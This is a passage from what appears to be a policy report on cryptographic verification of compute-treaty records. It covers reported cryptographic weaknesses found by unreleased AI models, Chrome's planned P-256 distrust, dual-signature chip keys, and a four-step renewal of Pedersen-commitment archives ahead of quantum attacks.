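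In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to such standards by mid-2027. Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries affect some systems in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not say which systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

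In the same week, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that replacement certificates may still use P-384 or RSA. The change matters for compute proofs because the fastest audited circuit for ECDSA, the bridge between BBS and ECDSA, and Cloudflare's prototype all handle P-256. A chip maker should not switch from P-384 to P-256 to make proofs faster.

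### Replacing the parts and renewing the records

The parties can't know which algorithm will fail next, so the treaty should define the claim without tying it to particular algorithms. Each chip's registry entry could hold two keys, one for ECDSA and one for a hash-based signature. Each reading would carry both signatures, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The parties would also keep a list of accepted algorithms, with an end date for each, as a public input to the proof. Otherwise an operator could choose the weakest algorithm that the software still accepted.

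Old records need renewing while the old assumptions still hold. For an archive of proofs and Pedersen commitments, the work has four steps:

1. The operator makes a new commitment to each old count, for example a salted SHA-384 hash.
2. It makes a hash-based zero-knowledge proof that the old and new commitments contain the same number.
3. The verifier checks the proof.
4. Both sides hash the whole archive, including the new proof and all earlier timestamps, and publish the result.

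The proof in step 2 would be worthless once a quantum computer exists, because the operator could then open the old commitment to any number. If the proof is made before then, it transfers the old guarantee to the hash. Opening a Pedersen commitment takes two multiplications of curve points, about the same work as checking an ECDSA signature. At the speeds estimated earlier for P-384, one thread would take seven or eight hours to renew the 400,000 closing commitments from ten years of the example fleet.

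In step 4, the parties must hash the files again with the new function. If they hashed only the old timestamps, someone who could find collisions in the old function might later swap one file for another. Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 internet standard for long-term archives, prescribes this kind of renewal.

Rival states may not learn of a weakness at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. If a treaty had been in force, the other side would have kept relying on the affected cryptography in the meantime. If the parties renewed their records on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, neither would have to wait for the other's warning, and a party that suddenly asked for an early renewal would alert the other to a possible weakness.
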